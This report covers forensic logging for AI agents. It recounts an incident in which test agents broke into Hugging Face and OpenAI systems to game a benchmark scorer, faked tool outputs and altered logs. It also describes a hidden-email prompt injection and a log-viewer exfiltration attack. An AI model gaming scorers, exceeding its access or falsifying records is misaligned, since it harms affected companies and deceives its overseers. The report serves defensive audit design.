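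An operator that plans to have a commercial model investigate its agents should test the model on realistic attack records beforehand, because a model that works well on ordinary transcripts may refuse to analyze those that record an attack.

Hugging Face's description of its evidence became more cautious. On 16 July it said it had analysed "the full attacker action log". On 27 July it said it had retrieved "some of the agent logs", and that the roughly 17,600 actions it counted were those it could recover.

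### What would have been known without those logs

Without the sandbox logs, Hugging Face would still have known about the intrusion. Its own records covered the servers the agents entered, and its monitoring had already raised the alarm. It could probably have found and closed the way in.

With only its own records, Hugging Face would have known much less about the preparations. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 3,779 recovered actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. About 28% of them took place on the first two days, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's records could have included only the part of that early activity that touched its website or other public services, such as tests of whether a leaked credential worked.

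The logs also contained attempts that failed or the agents only simulated. According to Fortune (2026), most of the 17,600 actions failed, and Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira noted that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services used a setting that only simulates the result. Someone who looked only for damage would have found none, but couldn't have told whether the agent had held back or had tried to cause damage and failed.

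Even with the logs, Hugging Face misjudged part of what had happened. Its timeline describes the attacker as a single agent that wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI later gave the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, to outside investigators from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had taken part. The agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer, although some also wanted solutions.

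OpenAI's records may have gaps too. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first command with full administrator rights that Hugging Face recovered from an outside sandbox dates from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. In OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran code in the Modal sandbox at 08:30 and first obtained confirmed administrator rights there at 11:34. If these are the same sandbox, OpenAI either lacks records of the earliest commands or did not count them as confirmed. Either would be hard to notice from OpenAI's timeline alone.

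A third set of records was public. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* explains how researchers found code that agents had stored in chains of shortened web links. The researchers followed the chains and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code. The links were still online more than two months after the attack.

The researchers told Hugging Face about the links on 21 September. Hugging Face already knew that the agents used link shorteners, but it did not know about this list. It said that the code duplicated material it already had. If that is true of all 80,000 pieces, it is good evidence that Hugging Face had missed little of this kind of code, because the list would probably have included some of anything it had missed. But Hugging Face made the comparison itself, and the researchers published their report only four days after telling the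 company.

Few victims of a hijacking could expect this much evidence from the attacker's side. Hugging Face got into the agents' base during the attack, and the attacker turned out to be a company willing to cooperate.

### What the companies said they had not found

Both companies published negative findings about the incident. The last column lists the records that would best support each claim, judging by what the agents did. The companies may have used different records.

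| Claim | What it covers | What it leaves out | Records that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host there) | Changes to public content | Reading of private content | Edit histories, checked with the owners |
| Hugging Face verified that its software supply chain was clean, naming container images and published packages | Software ready to run or distribute | Private source code | Comparison of each file with a trusted copy or a fresh build |
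| Hugging Face said the only customer content accessed was in five datasets | Customers' content | The company's own code, credentials and messages | Access logs for every dataset and storage area |
| OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran a substituted container image | Use of the image inside OpenAI | The substitution itself, which OpenAI confirmed | Download logs and start-up records from every machine that could have run it |

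The first claim is hard to check because the agents had real users' credentials. Some of these allowed edits, so only a dataset's owner could say whether an edit under the owner's name was genuine. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their credentials and review recent activity, but it didn't say how many had done so.

"Tampering" is also open to interpretation. OpenAI reports that agents used public Hugging Face datasets to pass commands and store private data they had taken. If the agents created those datasets, OpenAI's report doesn't contradict Hugging Face's claim. If a dataset belonged to someone else, adding files to it could count as tampering even if the agents didn't change the existing files.

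OpenAI also found that on 26 May, agents in a different experiment had used leaked credentials to create content on Hugging Face, including two small apps that relayed the agents' internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. A user who checked their account activity only for the days of the July intrusion would miss anything the agents had done with the account in May.

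The second claim is stronger than "no evidence", because "verified clean" implies that someone checked the files and confirmed they were clean. However, OpenAI later disclosed that on 13 July, agents had changed code in a private Hugging Face repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main version. This made Hugging Face's automated build system run code that sent a signal over the network. Someone closed the proposal, and the change never reached the main version or a released product.

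Hugging Face's claim can still be true, since it covers only container images and published packages. But many readers would take "software supply chain" to include source code and build systems. To show that the proposal did no harm, Hugging Face would need the repository's history and the build system's logs, including a record of which credentials the code could access while it ran.

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it was still investigating whether customer data had been affected. Its statement about five datasets came later, and the wording varies. In one version of Hugging Face's timeline, the datasets contained solutions to the tests. In the version that Schneier on Security quotes, their names and files "suggest a connection" to the tests. The second wording is more careful because it makes clear that Hugging Face inferred what the datasets were for. The agents also downloaded private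 code and, according to Swarm traces, searched the company's internal Slack messages, so they saw more than the five datasets.

The last claim concerns a container image, a packaged program that a machine can download and start. Agents had put their own image on OpenAI's package server under a trusted image's name, so any machine that requested the trusted image could have received theirs instead. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that another workload had downloaded or run the image.

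The package server's download log would be the obvious record to check, but it might not be reliable if it was kept only on that server, where agents gained administrator rights on 13 July. Start-up records on the machines that run the images would be better evidence. On 19 July, though, agents also took control of a cluster of OpenAI's machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they altered any of these logs. It is specific about what it says didn't happen, but it doesn't name the records behind that claim, so an outsider can't judge how likely its search was to find such an event.

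OpenAI also makes claims about other companies' systems. It has found no evidence that the agents affected Organization 1 beyond using one customer's account, but Organization 1 holds most of the records needed to check this. For Modal, OpenAI quotes the company's own confirmation that its platform was not compromised, which is better evidence because Modal can examine its own logs.

### False outputs in the transcripts

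The outside investigators also examined whether the agents had tampered with their own records. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the METR and Redwood report, writes that over 7% of about 1,300 transcripts contained deliberately false tool outputs, all easy to notice, and that the investigators saw no successful edit of the source records.

The 7% is a minimum, because it excludes any false output that nobody could recognise. The false outputs that were counted were all easy to notice, but subtler ones could have been missed. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the test's automated scorer. Unlike a hijacker, they seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

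OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but none affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. That seems to conflict with the 7%, unless OpenAI means that nobody altered the logs afterward. A log can accurately record what a tool returned even if that output was false. So even with an unaltered transcript, an investigator can't assume that every command did what it appears to have done. The records of the system each command acted on would be a better check.

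Wijk and colleagues say their data left out a small share of the agents' messages and activity, and that they had to reconstruct timestamps, which may be slightly wrong. Because the transcripts were so long, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that analyzing roughly one week of activity this way used about $400,000 worth of AI credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

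They also had to ask for more complete data because, as with Anthropic's January run, only more records could fill the gaps in the transcripts. After they described these gaps in their second draft, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set of data.

The outside investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not assess how well OpenAI had conducted its own. It also excluded the later attacks on OpenAI's systems, including those of 19 July, when agents took control of the cluster. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents also controlled its transcript storage. The outside finding that nobody had edited the source records therefore doesn't cover 19 July, when agents had some of their widest access to OpenAI's systems.

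## What an agent's audit trail would have to record

Hugging Face and OpenAI could fill gaps in each other's records, but after a hijacking an operator usually has only its own records and perhaps its provider's. It can't add to them retroactively, so it has to anticipate what an investigator will ask and record the fields that would answer those questions.

### Six questions and the fields that answer them

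- What did the agent read? The log needs every input the model received, including emails, web pages, images, tool results and entries retrieved from memory. For some purposes a hash, or digital fingerprint, can replace the text itself.
- Where did each input come from? The log needs the sender, web address or file name. For a memory entry, it needs the number of the run that wrote the entry, or the trail ends there.
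- What were the agent's instructions? The log needs the user's request, the operator's standing instructions as they stood that day, the tool descriptions and the exact model version. The model reads the tool descriptions too, so an attacker who controls a tool can hide instructions in them.
- What did the agent do? The log needs each tool call with its arguments and result, each change to memory, and each further agent that the agent started.
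- Under whose authority did it act? The log needs the user's identity, the agent's own identity, the permissions the user delegated, and any approval the user gave along the way.
- What left the system? The log needs the recipient and content of every message and upload, and the full address of every web request, because an agent can leak data inside a web address.

The entries also need to be linked. Each result needs the ID of the call that produced it, and each subagent's run needs the ID of its parent run. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a suspicious message from a subagent may never trace it to an email its parent read. The log should also record when nothing happened, such as "No memory entries read", because an investigator can't tell from a missing field whether the agent read any.

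The Frontier Model Forum considers the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, a natural place for logging because the agent's actions pass through it. But when the agent runs a script, the harness may record only the command that started it, so the operator also needs a firewall or similar system to record where the script sent data.

### One hijacked run in two logs

The following table shows the furniture maker's hijacked run, with invented details. The middle column is a thin log, which contains only metadata, and the right-hand column lists what a full log would add.

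| Time | Thin log | What the full log adds |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Run 881 starts | Employee 12's request to answer the supplier's question about delivery dates; standing instructions, model version and tool descriptions; permission to read mail and files and to send mail for employee 12; no parent run |
| 09:14:05 | Agent reads message 5512 | The supplier's address; the full text, including a hidden paragraph that asks for the price agreements and gives a second address |
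| 09:14:09 | Agent reads file 207 | A search for "delivery schedule"; the text of the schedule |
| 09:14:13 | Agent reads file 344 | A search for "price agreements"; the text of the agreements |
| 09:14:18 | Agent sends message 5513 | The supplier's address; the text of the reply |
| 09:14:21 | Agent sends message 5514 | The second address; file 344 as an attachment; no approval requested |
| 09:14:23 | Run 881 ends | The final reply to the employee, which mentions only the answer to the supplier; no memory entries read or written; no other agents started |

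The two logs answer the six questions to very different degrees.

| Question | Thin log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | One message and two files, by number | Their text at the time |
| Where did it come from? | No answer | The supplier's email and the company's file store |
| What were its instructions? | No answer | To answer a question about delivery dates |
| What did it do? | Three reads and two messages | The same, with search terms and results |
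| Under whose authority? | The agent's account | Employee 12's permission, but for a different task |
| What left the system? | Two messages | A reply to the supplier, and the price agreements to a stranger |

Adding recipients would be the easiest improvement to the thin log. It would show that message 5514 went to an unfamiliar address, which is a good reason to investigate, but not why the agent sent the message. In the full log, the price agreements appear in the supplier's email before the agent searches for them, and the employee never mentions them.

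Even the full log doesn't show whether the supplier wrote the hidden paragraph or someone had broken into the supplier's mailbox. It also doesn't show who opened the attachment at the other end.

### What existing formats capture

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the monitoring data software produces. Its generative AI group started in April 2024 with records of single model calls. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, the group's conventions now cover six layers, including agents, tool calls, content capture and quality evaluation.

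An operator that accepts the defaults gets something close to the thin log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only two fields in every record of an agent call, the type of operation and the provider. Software should add the agent's name and version and the conversation's ID when it has them. The number of tokens the model read is a recommended field, but the messages and the agent's standing instructions are "Opt-In". With these defaults, the furniture maker could see how long the model's input was but not what it contained.

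Content capture still appears to be off by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* say only that software "MAY" capture what users send to the model. An August 2026 guide from TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, described content capture as opt-in and supported that default because prompts are more sensitive than ordinary diagnostic data. It adds that the separate event for recording full inputs and outputs isn't yet available in every programming language, so some operators may be unable to turn it on.

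The agent conventions are also still in development. Software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep its old format until the operator switches to the new one, so two agents at one company may record the same action differently.

Individual engineers have submitted competing audit trail formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and none of these is an IETF standard. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes twelve mandatory fields, which identify the agent, its version, the session, the action and its outcome, and link each entry to the previous one. It would also require high-risk systems to write one entry before any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message, and another afterwards, so that an investigator can tell whether a permission check came before the action.

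However, Sharif's log format permits only hashes of inputs and outputs, so an operator that wants the raw text has to keep it in a separate system and link it to the log. The format also lacks standard fields for an email's sender and for memory reads and writes, so the log alone couldn't show where the hidden paragraph came from.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) instead defines a format for the conversation itself, including the messages exchanged. A third draft, submitted to the IETF in May 2026, concentrates on authority. It notes that audit systems often record isolated events without the user's intent or the chain of delegation, and proposes passing this context between systems so that their logs can be connected. The furniture maker would need elements of all three formats.

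Older security standards don't fill the gap. The Frontier Model Forum lists several frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, as still relevant to the infrastructure that agents run on. Under one of them, a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, logs should record the type, time, place, source and outcome of each event and the identities involved. A log can include all of that and still omit what the agent read. Sharif also explains how the proposed format would meet several standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but this is Sharif's own reading, not an assessment by ISO.

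Some security designs could produce the missing information about sources as a by-product. CaMeL, which the Frontier Model Forum describes, turns a user's request into program code and tracks where each piece of data came from as the code runs. If the operator saved this tracking data, an investigator could see that the second address came from the supplier's email.

### What EU law requires, and from when

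The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to a system, and monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

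Providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same rule for deployers. Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, especially data protection law.

These duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for many high-risk systems. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't change the wording of the three logging rules. They now apply from these dates:

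- 2 December 2027 for systems whose uses appear in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, if the product needs an independent assessment

Systems already on the market by the relevant date, and later copies of the same type, are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Providers often replace the model behind an agent, so the exemption may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

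The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19, but not those in Article 26, for products whose own safety laws provide equivalent protection. Operators should also check the dates in technical documents, since Sharif's August 2026 draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, more than three weeks after the Omnibus changed it.

Many agents fall outside these rules. The law firm Arthur Cox says that classification under Annex III depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system. An assistant intended for answering a supplier's emails isn't on the list, but it would probably be high-risk if its provider sold it for ranking job applicants. Even in a listed area, a system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk. Surapani and colleagues warn that the high-risk category is narrower than people often assume.

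General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the draft counts such an assistant as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including contracts and instructions. A provider could therefore keep its assistant out of the category by wording its terms consistently.

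Agents outside the category must still meet some transparency duties, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) summarises. For example, providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, but this produces no record of a run. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI privately. *Right to History* (2026) points out that no provider controls the log when someone runs an agent on their own hardware, and proposes software that gives the owner a complete record of the agent's actions.

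A high-risk agent's log could also comply with Article 12 and still lack the detail needed to detect a hijacking. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify a log of an agent's session. Surapani and colleagues argue that the law will require high-risk agents to have records showing who authorised what. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more cautious about Article 12 and relies mainly on Article 14, which requires effective human oversight. On that reading, a log that a supervisor can't use to answer a question also provides no evidence that effective oversight was possible. Until regulators or courts settle what these articles require, compliance is weak evidence that an operator could find a hijacked run.

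### Whether six months is long enough

Keeping records for six months would have preserved those from the first day until discovery in six of the eight agent incidents whose discovery delays are known. The exceptions are Anthropic's January incident and the agents' use of a web security service. Twelve months would have been enough in all eight.

Most of the eight cases involved AI developers' own tests, to which the Act's logging duties would probably not have applied. They are useful only as a guide to how long discovery can take, and probably an optimistic one, since attackers try to hide. In Mandiant's data, 13% of non-ransomware break-ins went undetected for more than six months.

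Sharif recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. Twelve months would be a sensible minimum for an agent that reads text from outsiders and can send data out, whatever its legal category, though the longest intrusions would still last longer than that.

### What a full log costs

Storage is cheap if the operator avoids saving the same text repeatedly. At each step, the harness usually sends the model the whole conversation so far. Suppose the first input is *s* kilobytes long, each step adds *a* kilobytes, and the run has *n* steps. Saving every input in full takes

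*ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 kilobytes

while saving each piece of text once takes only

*s* + *an* kilobytes

With invented but plausible values of *s* = 20, *a* = 5 and *n* = 20, the first method takes 1,350 kilobytes per run and the second takes 120. The second also requires a record of which pieces the model saw at each step. For example, some harnesses replace older text with a summary to save space. The log then has to include the summary, because the model read it instead of the original text from then on.

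For a million runs a year, the second method produces 120 gigabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's transcripts costs about $29 a year. Screenshots take more space: if a browser agent takes a half-megabyte screenshot at each of its 20 steps, a million runs produce 10 terabytes, which cost about $2,400 a year to store.

Reading the transcripts costs far more than storing them. At roughly four bytes per token, the 120 gigabytes of text contain about 30 billion tokens. If an AI reviewer costs $1 per million tokens, a single pass costs $30,000, about a thousand times as much as a year's storage. An operator can postpone that expense until it has a reason to search, provided it has kept the text.

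### Private data in the log

The stronger objection to full logs is that they contain private information. The furniture maker's log would include its price agreements and emails from its suppliers and customers. Many of those people never chose to use an agent and may not know that one read their messages.

The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a specific purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. The Digital Omnibus leaves these rules in force. An operator in the EU therefore needs a reason for each kind of record it keeps, and possible future usefulness is unlikely to be enough. Investigating compromises is a more specific purpose, and it is a clearer reason to keep the text of outside emails than to keep every private question employees ask an assistant.

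Besides holding passwords and other secrets worth stealing, a log can leak data when someone opens it, as PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes. The security firm built a test application for checking bank customers' identities and attacked it as follows:

1. A web page with hidden instructions makes the model write a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the customer's private data in the link's address.
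2. The application recognises the response as malicious and blocks it, so nothing leaks.
3. A developer opens the blocked conversation in OpenAI's log viewer to find out what happened.
4. The viewer tries to load the image and, in doing so, sends the private data to the attacker.

The investigation completes an attack that the application had stopped. PromptArmor reported the flaw in November 2025. Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, closed the case in December as not applicable. OpenAI reopened it in January 2026, after PromptArmor had published its findings, and said it was working on a fix. Operators can avoid this particular attack by using a viewer that displays records as plain text and loads no external content.

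### Ways of keeping less, and what each one loses

Logging only hashes of what the agent read takes the least storage. If the supplier's email is still in the mailbox, an investigator can hash it and compare the result with the log, and a match confirms that the agent read exactly that text. If the email has been deleted, the investigator can't recover its text from the hash. Nor can investigators use hashes to find unknown injections, and changing a single character of a known injection is enough to prevent a match.

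Separate hashes of each email and file are much more useful than a single hash of the model's entire input. The single hash matches only if the investigator can reconstruct the whole input exactly, including the standing instructions and every tool result.

Hashing doesn't always protect privacy, either. Someone who steals the log could hash every possible phone number and look for matches. Sharif writes that a fingerprint of the full content can't be reversed, but also tells operators to check their logs for personal data "even in hashed form". Adding a secret key to the hash calculation prevents this guessing, but then only people with the key can check a match.

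Operators can also remove names, addresses and passwords before saving a transcript. In the furniture maker's case, this could destroy the best clue by blanking out the second email address. Replacing each address with its own code, the same one every time, would still show that the file went to the address in the hidden paragraph.

When someone has the right to have their data erased, Sharif proposes replacing the log entry with a marker that keeps the entry's number, time and original type. An investigator can no longer read the content, but can see that it was removed and count it as a gap in what the search covered.

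Encrypted escrow preserves the full text but limits who can read it. The operator's software encrypts each transcript as it saves it, and an outside party, such as a law firm, holds the key. If that party loses the key, the text is unrecoverable. Until the outside party unlocks the text, the operator can search only metadata, so a search that finds nothing could still miss evidence in the text. Running a detector before encryption helps with known attacks but not with techniques that become known later. For those, the outside party could unlock only the runs in which the agent read an outside message and then sent something out.

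According to the Frontier Model Forum, how to monitor agents without compromising users' privacy is an open research problem, so operators may have to combine several of these methods.

With tiered retention, an operator keeps detailed records for a short time and simpler ones for longer, such as full text for 90 days and metadata for two years. If hijackings go unnoticed for as long as ordinary espionage, the text from the first day will often be gone by the time anyone looks. The operator would do better to keep the text longest for the riskiest runs, in which the agent read something from outside and then sent data out, changed a permission or wrote to memory. This rule would keep the text of the hijacked run longest, but it would miss a leak through a channel the operator hadn't thought of.

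The evidence of where a false memory entry came from may be in a transcript from months earlier. The operator should therefore keep the transcript of any run that wrote an entry to memory for as long as that entry remains, and start the usual retention period only after deleting the entry.

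## How outsiders could check the records and the claim

An operator with full records may still fail to convince anyone, because whoever keeps a log can usually change it, and an intruder or the agent itself may be able to as well. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents altered some action logs they could reach during the Hugging Face intrusion. An outsider needs to know that the log is unaltered and complete, and that the operator's search would probably have found a compromise.

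### How a log can reveal changes

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits the second entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the third. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash, so the operator has to give a recent hash to somebody else. Chains are also slow to check, because proving that one entry belongs to the log can require going through all the others.

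A Merkle tree solves the second problem by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Suppose the furniture maker logs four events from its hijacked run. Real hashes are long strings, so this example uses small invented numbers and a toy rule for combining them. The rule multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 5, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

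| Entry | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads message 5512 | 12 |
| 2 | Agent reads file 344 | 40 |
| 3 | Agent sends message 5513 | 7 |
| 4 | Agent sends message 5514 | 63 |

1. Combine the hashes of entries 1 and 2: 3 × 12 + 5 × 40 = 236, which leaves 42.
2. Combine the hashes of entries 3 and 4: 3 × 7 + 5 × 63 = 336, which leaves 45.
3. Combine the two results: 3 × 42 + 5 × 45 = 351, which leaves 60. This is the root.
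4. Publish the root, or give it to an outsider.

If someone later changes the recipient in entry 4, its hash changes, say to 18. The second pair then gives 14 and the root becomes 2, which doesn't match the published 60. A forger could easily find a false entry that fits the toy rule, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern hash function.

To prove that entry 4 was in the log, the furniture maker shows the outsider that entry and the numbers 7 and 42. The outsider hashes the entry to get 63, combines 7 with 63 to get 45, and combines 42 with 45 to get 60. This is called an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require showing the text of the other entries. Even for a log of a million entries, it needs only about 20 hashes.

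A consistency proof shows that the operator has removed nothing since it published an earlier root. Suppose the furniture maker published 42 as the root when the log had only two entries. It now supplies 45, which the outsider combines with 42 to get 60. The first two entries must therefore still be at the start of the log, unchanged.

These methods have been around for years. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) cites Merkle's 1988 paper for the tree, Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper for the method's origins in digital timestamping, and Crosby and Wallach's 2009 paper for efficient logs. According to *Right to History*, Crosby and Wallach's proof was only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency uses the same method for the certificates that let browsers check a website's identity. Its public logs cover billions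 of certificates, and anyone can search them for one that should not have been issued.

To check a log reliably, an outsider needs their own copy of its root. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed changes to the last entry. The signed log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also fails to reveal deletions from the end. An operator could also show different people two valid versions of a log, which Bindschaedler and colleagues could detect only by comparing the logs with published roots.

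They published their roots on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to trust. A company and its customers could instead agree on an auditor or a timestamping service. Events since the last root remain unprotected, so an operator that sends its auditor one root each evening risks losing up to a day's evidence.

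### What an unaltered log can leave out

A tamper-evident log shows that nobody changed the entries after the last root, but not that every action has an entry or that the entries were true when the software wrote them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave the harness of a coding agent a hash chain and then made the harness falsify its records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

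Logs also lose entries when no one is being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found replies missing for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that existing loggers lost between 31% and 98% of their data under heavy load. Their own recorder, Nitro, runs in the operating system's kernel and lost almost none.

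Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method of reading a log can detect omitted actions if the agent controls what goes into the log. Suppose a person must approve every email. The agent sends two approved emails and an unapproved third, which it leaves out of the log. Its log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only the two approved emails, so someone who has only the log can't tell whether a person approved every email. Signatures and hashes don't help, because leaving out the third email changes none of the logged entries.

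### How to find missing entries

The remedy is a second record that the agent can't write to. Dai and colleagues placed a recorder outside the harness to capture the traffic between harness and model, then compared the two records in both directions. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

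An operator can also compare its log with the records of systems the agent uses. In an example from Yue Zhao and colleagues, an email gateway records four messages with attachments leaving the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three, all with valid signatures. The agent may have bypassed the log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The operator should compare the recipient and attachment of each message as well as the totals, because a log can list an action without its details. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls such an action covered but not recoverable.

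Reconciling the furniture maker's log with the mail server's records wouldn't by itself expose the hijacking, because the two would agree on every message. Outsiders would learn only that the log lists everything the agent sent, including message 5514, so a review of the log might find it.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the services an agent calls should issue receipts. The mail service would sign a receipt for each request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and add it to a public tamper-evident log. The agent couldn't forge a receipt, because it doesn't have the service's key. But an attacker's own service has no reason to issue honest receipts, and the public log could return ten valid receipts and omit ten others. Services also gain little from issuing receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. For now, operators have to rely on the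 ordinary logs of their mail service and file store.

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check the recording software. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, some processors can run a program in an isolated area and provide cryptographic proof that its code is unmodified. An outsider could use this to confirm remotely that an operator is running a published version of the logging software. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which protects both the agents and their log in this way, even from the cloud company. Starting a separate protected machine for each agent took about 18 seconds, so Omega runs many agents in one. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a complete attestation took about 1.2 seconds.

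Attestation doesn't prove that the software is free of bugs or that the agent couldn't bypass it. The table lists the overhead of running several prototypes and what each can miss.

| Prototype | What it provides | Measured cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, Merkle tree and published roots | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Actions that never reach the recorder |
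| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | Signed log, plus identity and permission checks | About 174 microseconds per request with one tool call | Deletions from the end of the log |
| *Right to History* | Merkle tree log on the user's own machine | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action | Changes by someone with full control of the machine |
| Figuera | Receipts from the services an agent calls | About 0.45 milliseconds and 467 bytes per receipt | Calls to services that issue no receipts |
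| *EnclaveX* | Hardware attestation | About 1.2 seconds per attestation | Bugs in the attested software |

Several of these figures come from a single laptop or artificial workloads, but a model call usually takes seconds, so a delay of a millisecond hardly matters. Incomplete recording is a bigger problem. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reports that a prototype recorded every expected model call but only about 65% of all the evidence its test scenarios required. Someone with the signing key could also sign a false record, and no later check would reveal it.

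### Measuring the search with planted compromises

Planting compromised runs among the real ones measures how well reviewers recognise a compromise, and the result is more convincing if an outsider runs the test:

1. The outsider hijacks a copy of the agent with several techniques, using test accounts so that no real data leaks.
2. The outsider lists the planted runs and publishes a hash of the list. The list stays secret, but nobody can change it later to improve the score.
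3. The outsider mixes the planted transcripts into a copy of the real ones, leaving the original log untouched.
4. The reviewers search that copy with their usual methods and budget, without knowing how many runs are planted.
5. The outsider reveals the list and counts how many planted runs the reviewers found for each technique.

Reviewers mustn't be able to spot a planted run just because it looks artificial. Dai and colleagues had a similar problem with their altered records, so they showed a strong AI model each original beside its altered copy. They accepted the alterations only if the model couldn't pick out the altered copies more often than chance, which took five rounds of repairs to achieve.

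Some planted runs should include a plausible excuse for what the agent does. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would have missed one of the company's own incidents because Claude's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

If the reviewers find 180 of 200 planted runs, their sensitivity on such runs is plausibly between 85% and 93%. But the overall rate can hide a serious weakness on one technique. If the planted runs include 40 for each of five techniques, the reviewers could reach 180 by finding every run for four techniques and only half for the fifth. The operator should therefore publish a rate for each technique.

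Planted runs can't show how much of the record the reviewers read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model audited 100 software files containing four planted defects. The model fully read every file that had a defect and reported two of the four defects. It never opened 25 other files, and its summary didn't mention them. An operator that uses an AI reviewer should keep a separate record of which transcripts the reviewer opened.

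### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

An outside reviewer can check only what the agreement with the company allows. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to an excerpt of their report posted on beSpacific (2026). They studied the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. As Wijk and colleagues explain, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security compromise. METR's report therefore can't confirm OpenAI's statements about which systems the agents didn't affect. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

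METR's agreement with Anthropic is wider. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. METR had published no findings by early December 2026, though preparing for the review had already led Anthropic to discover its January incident.

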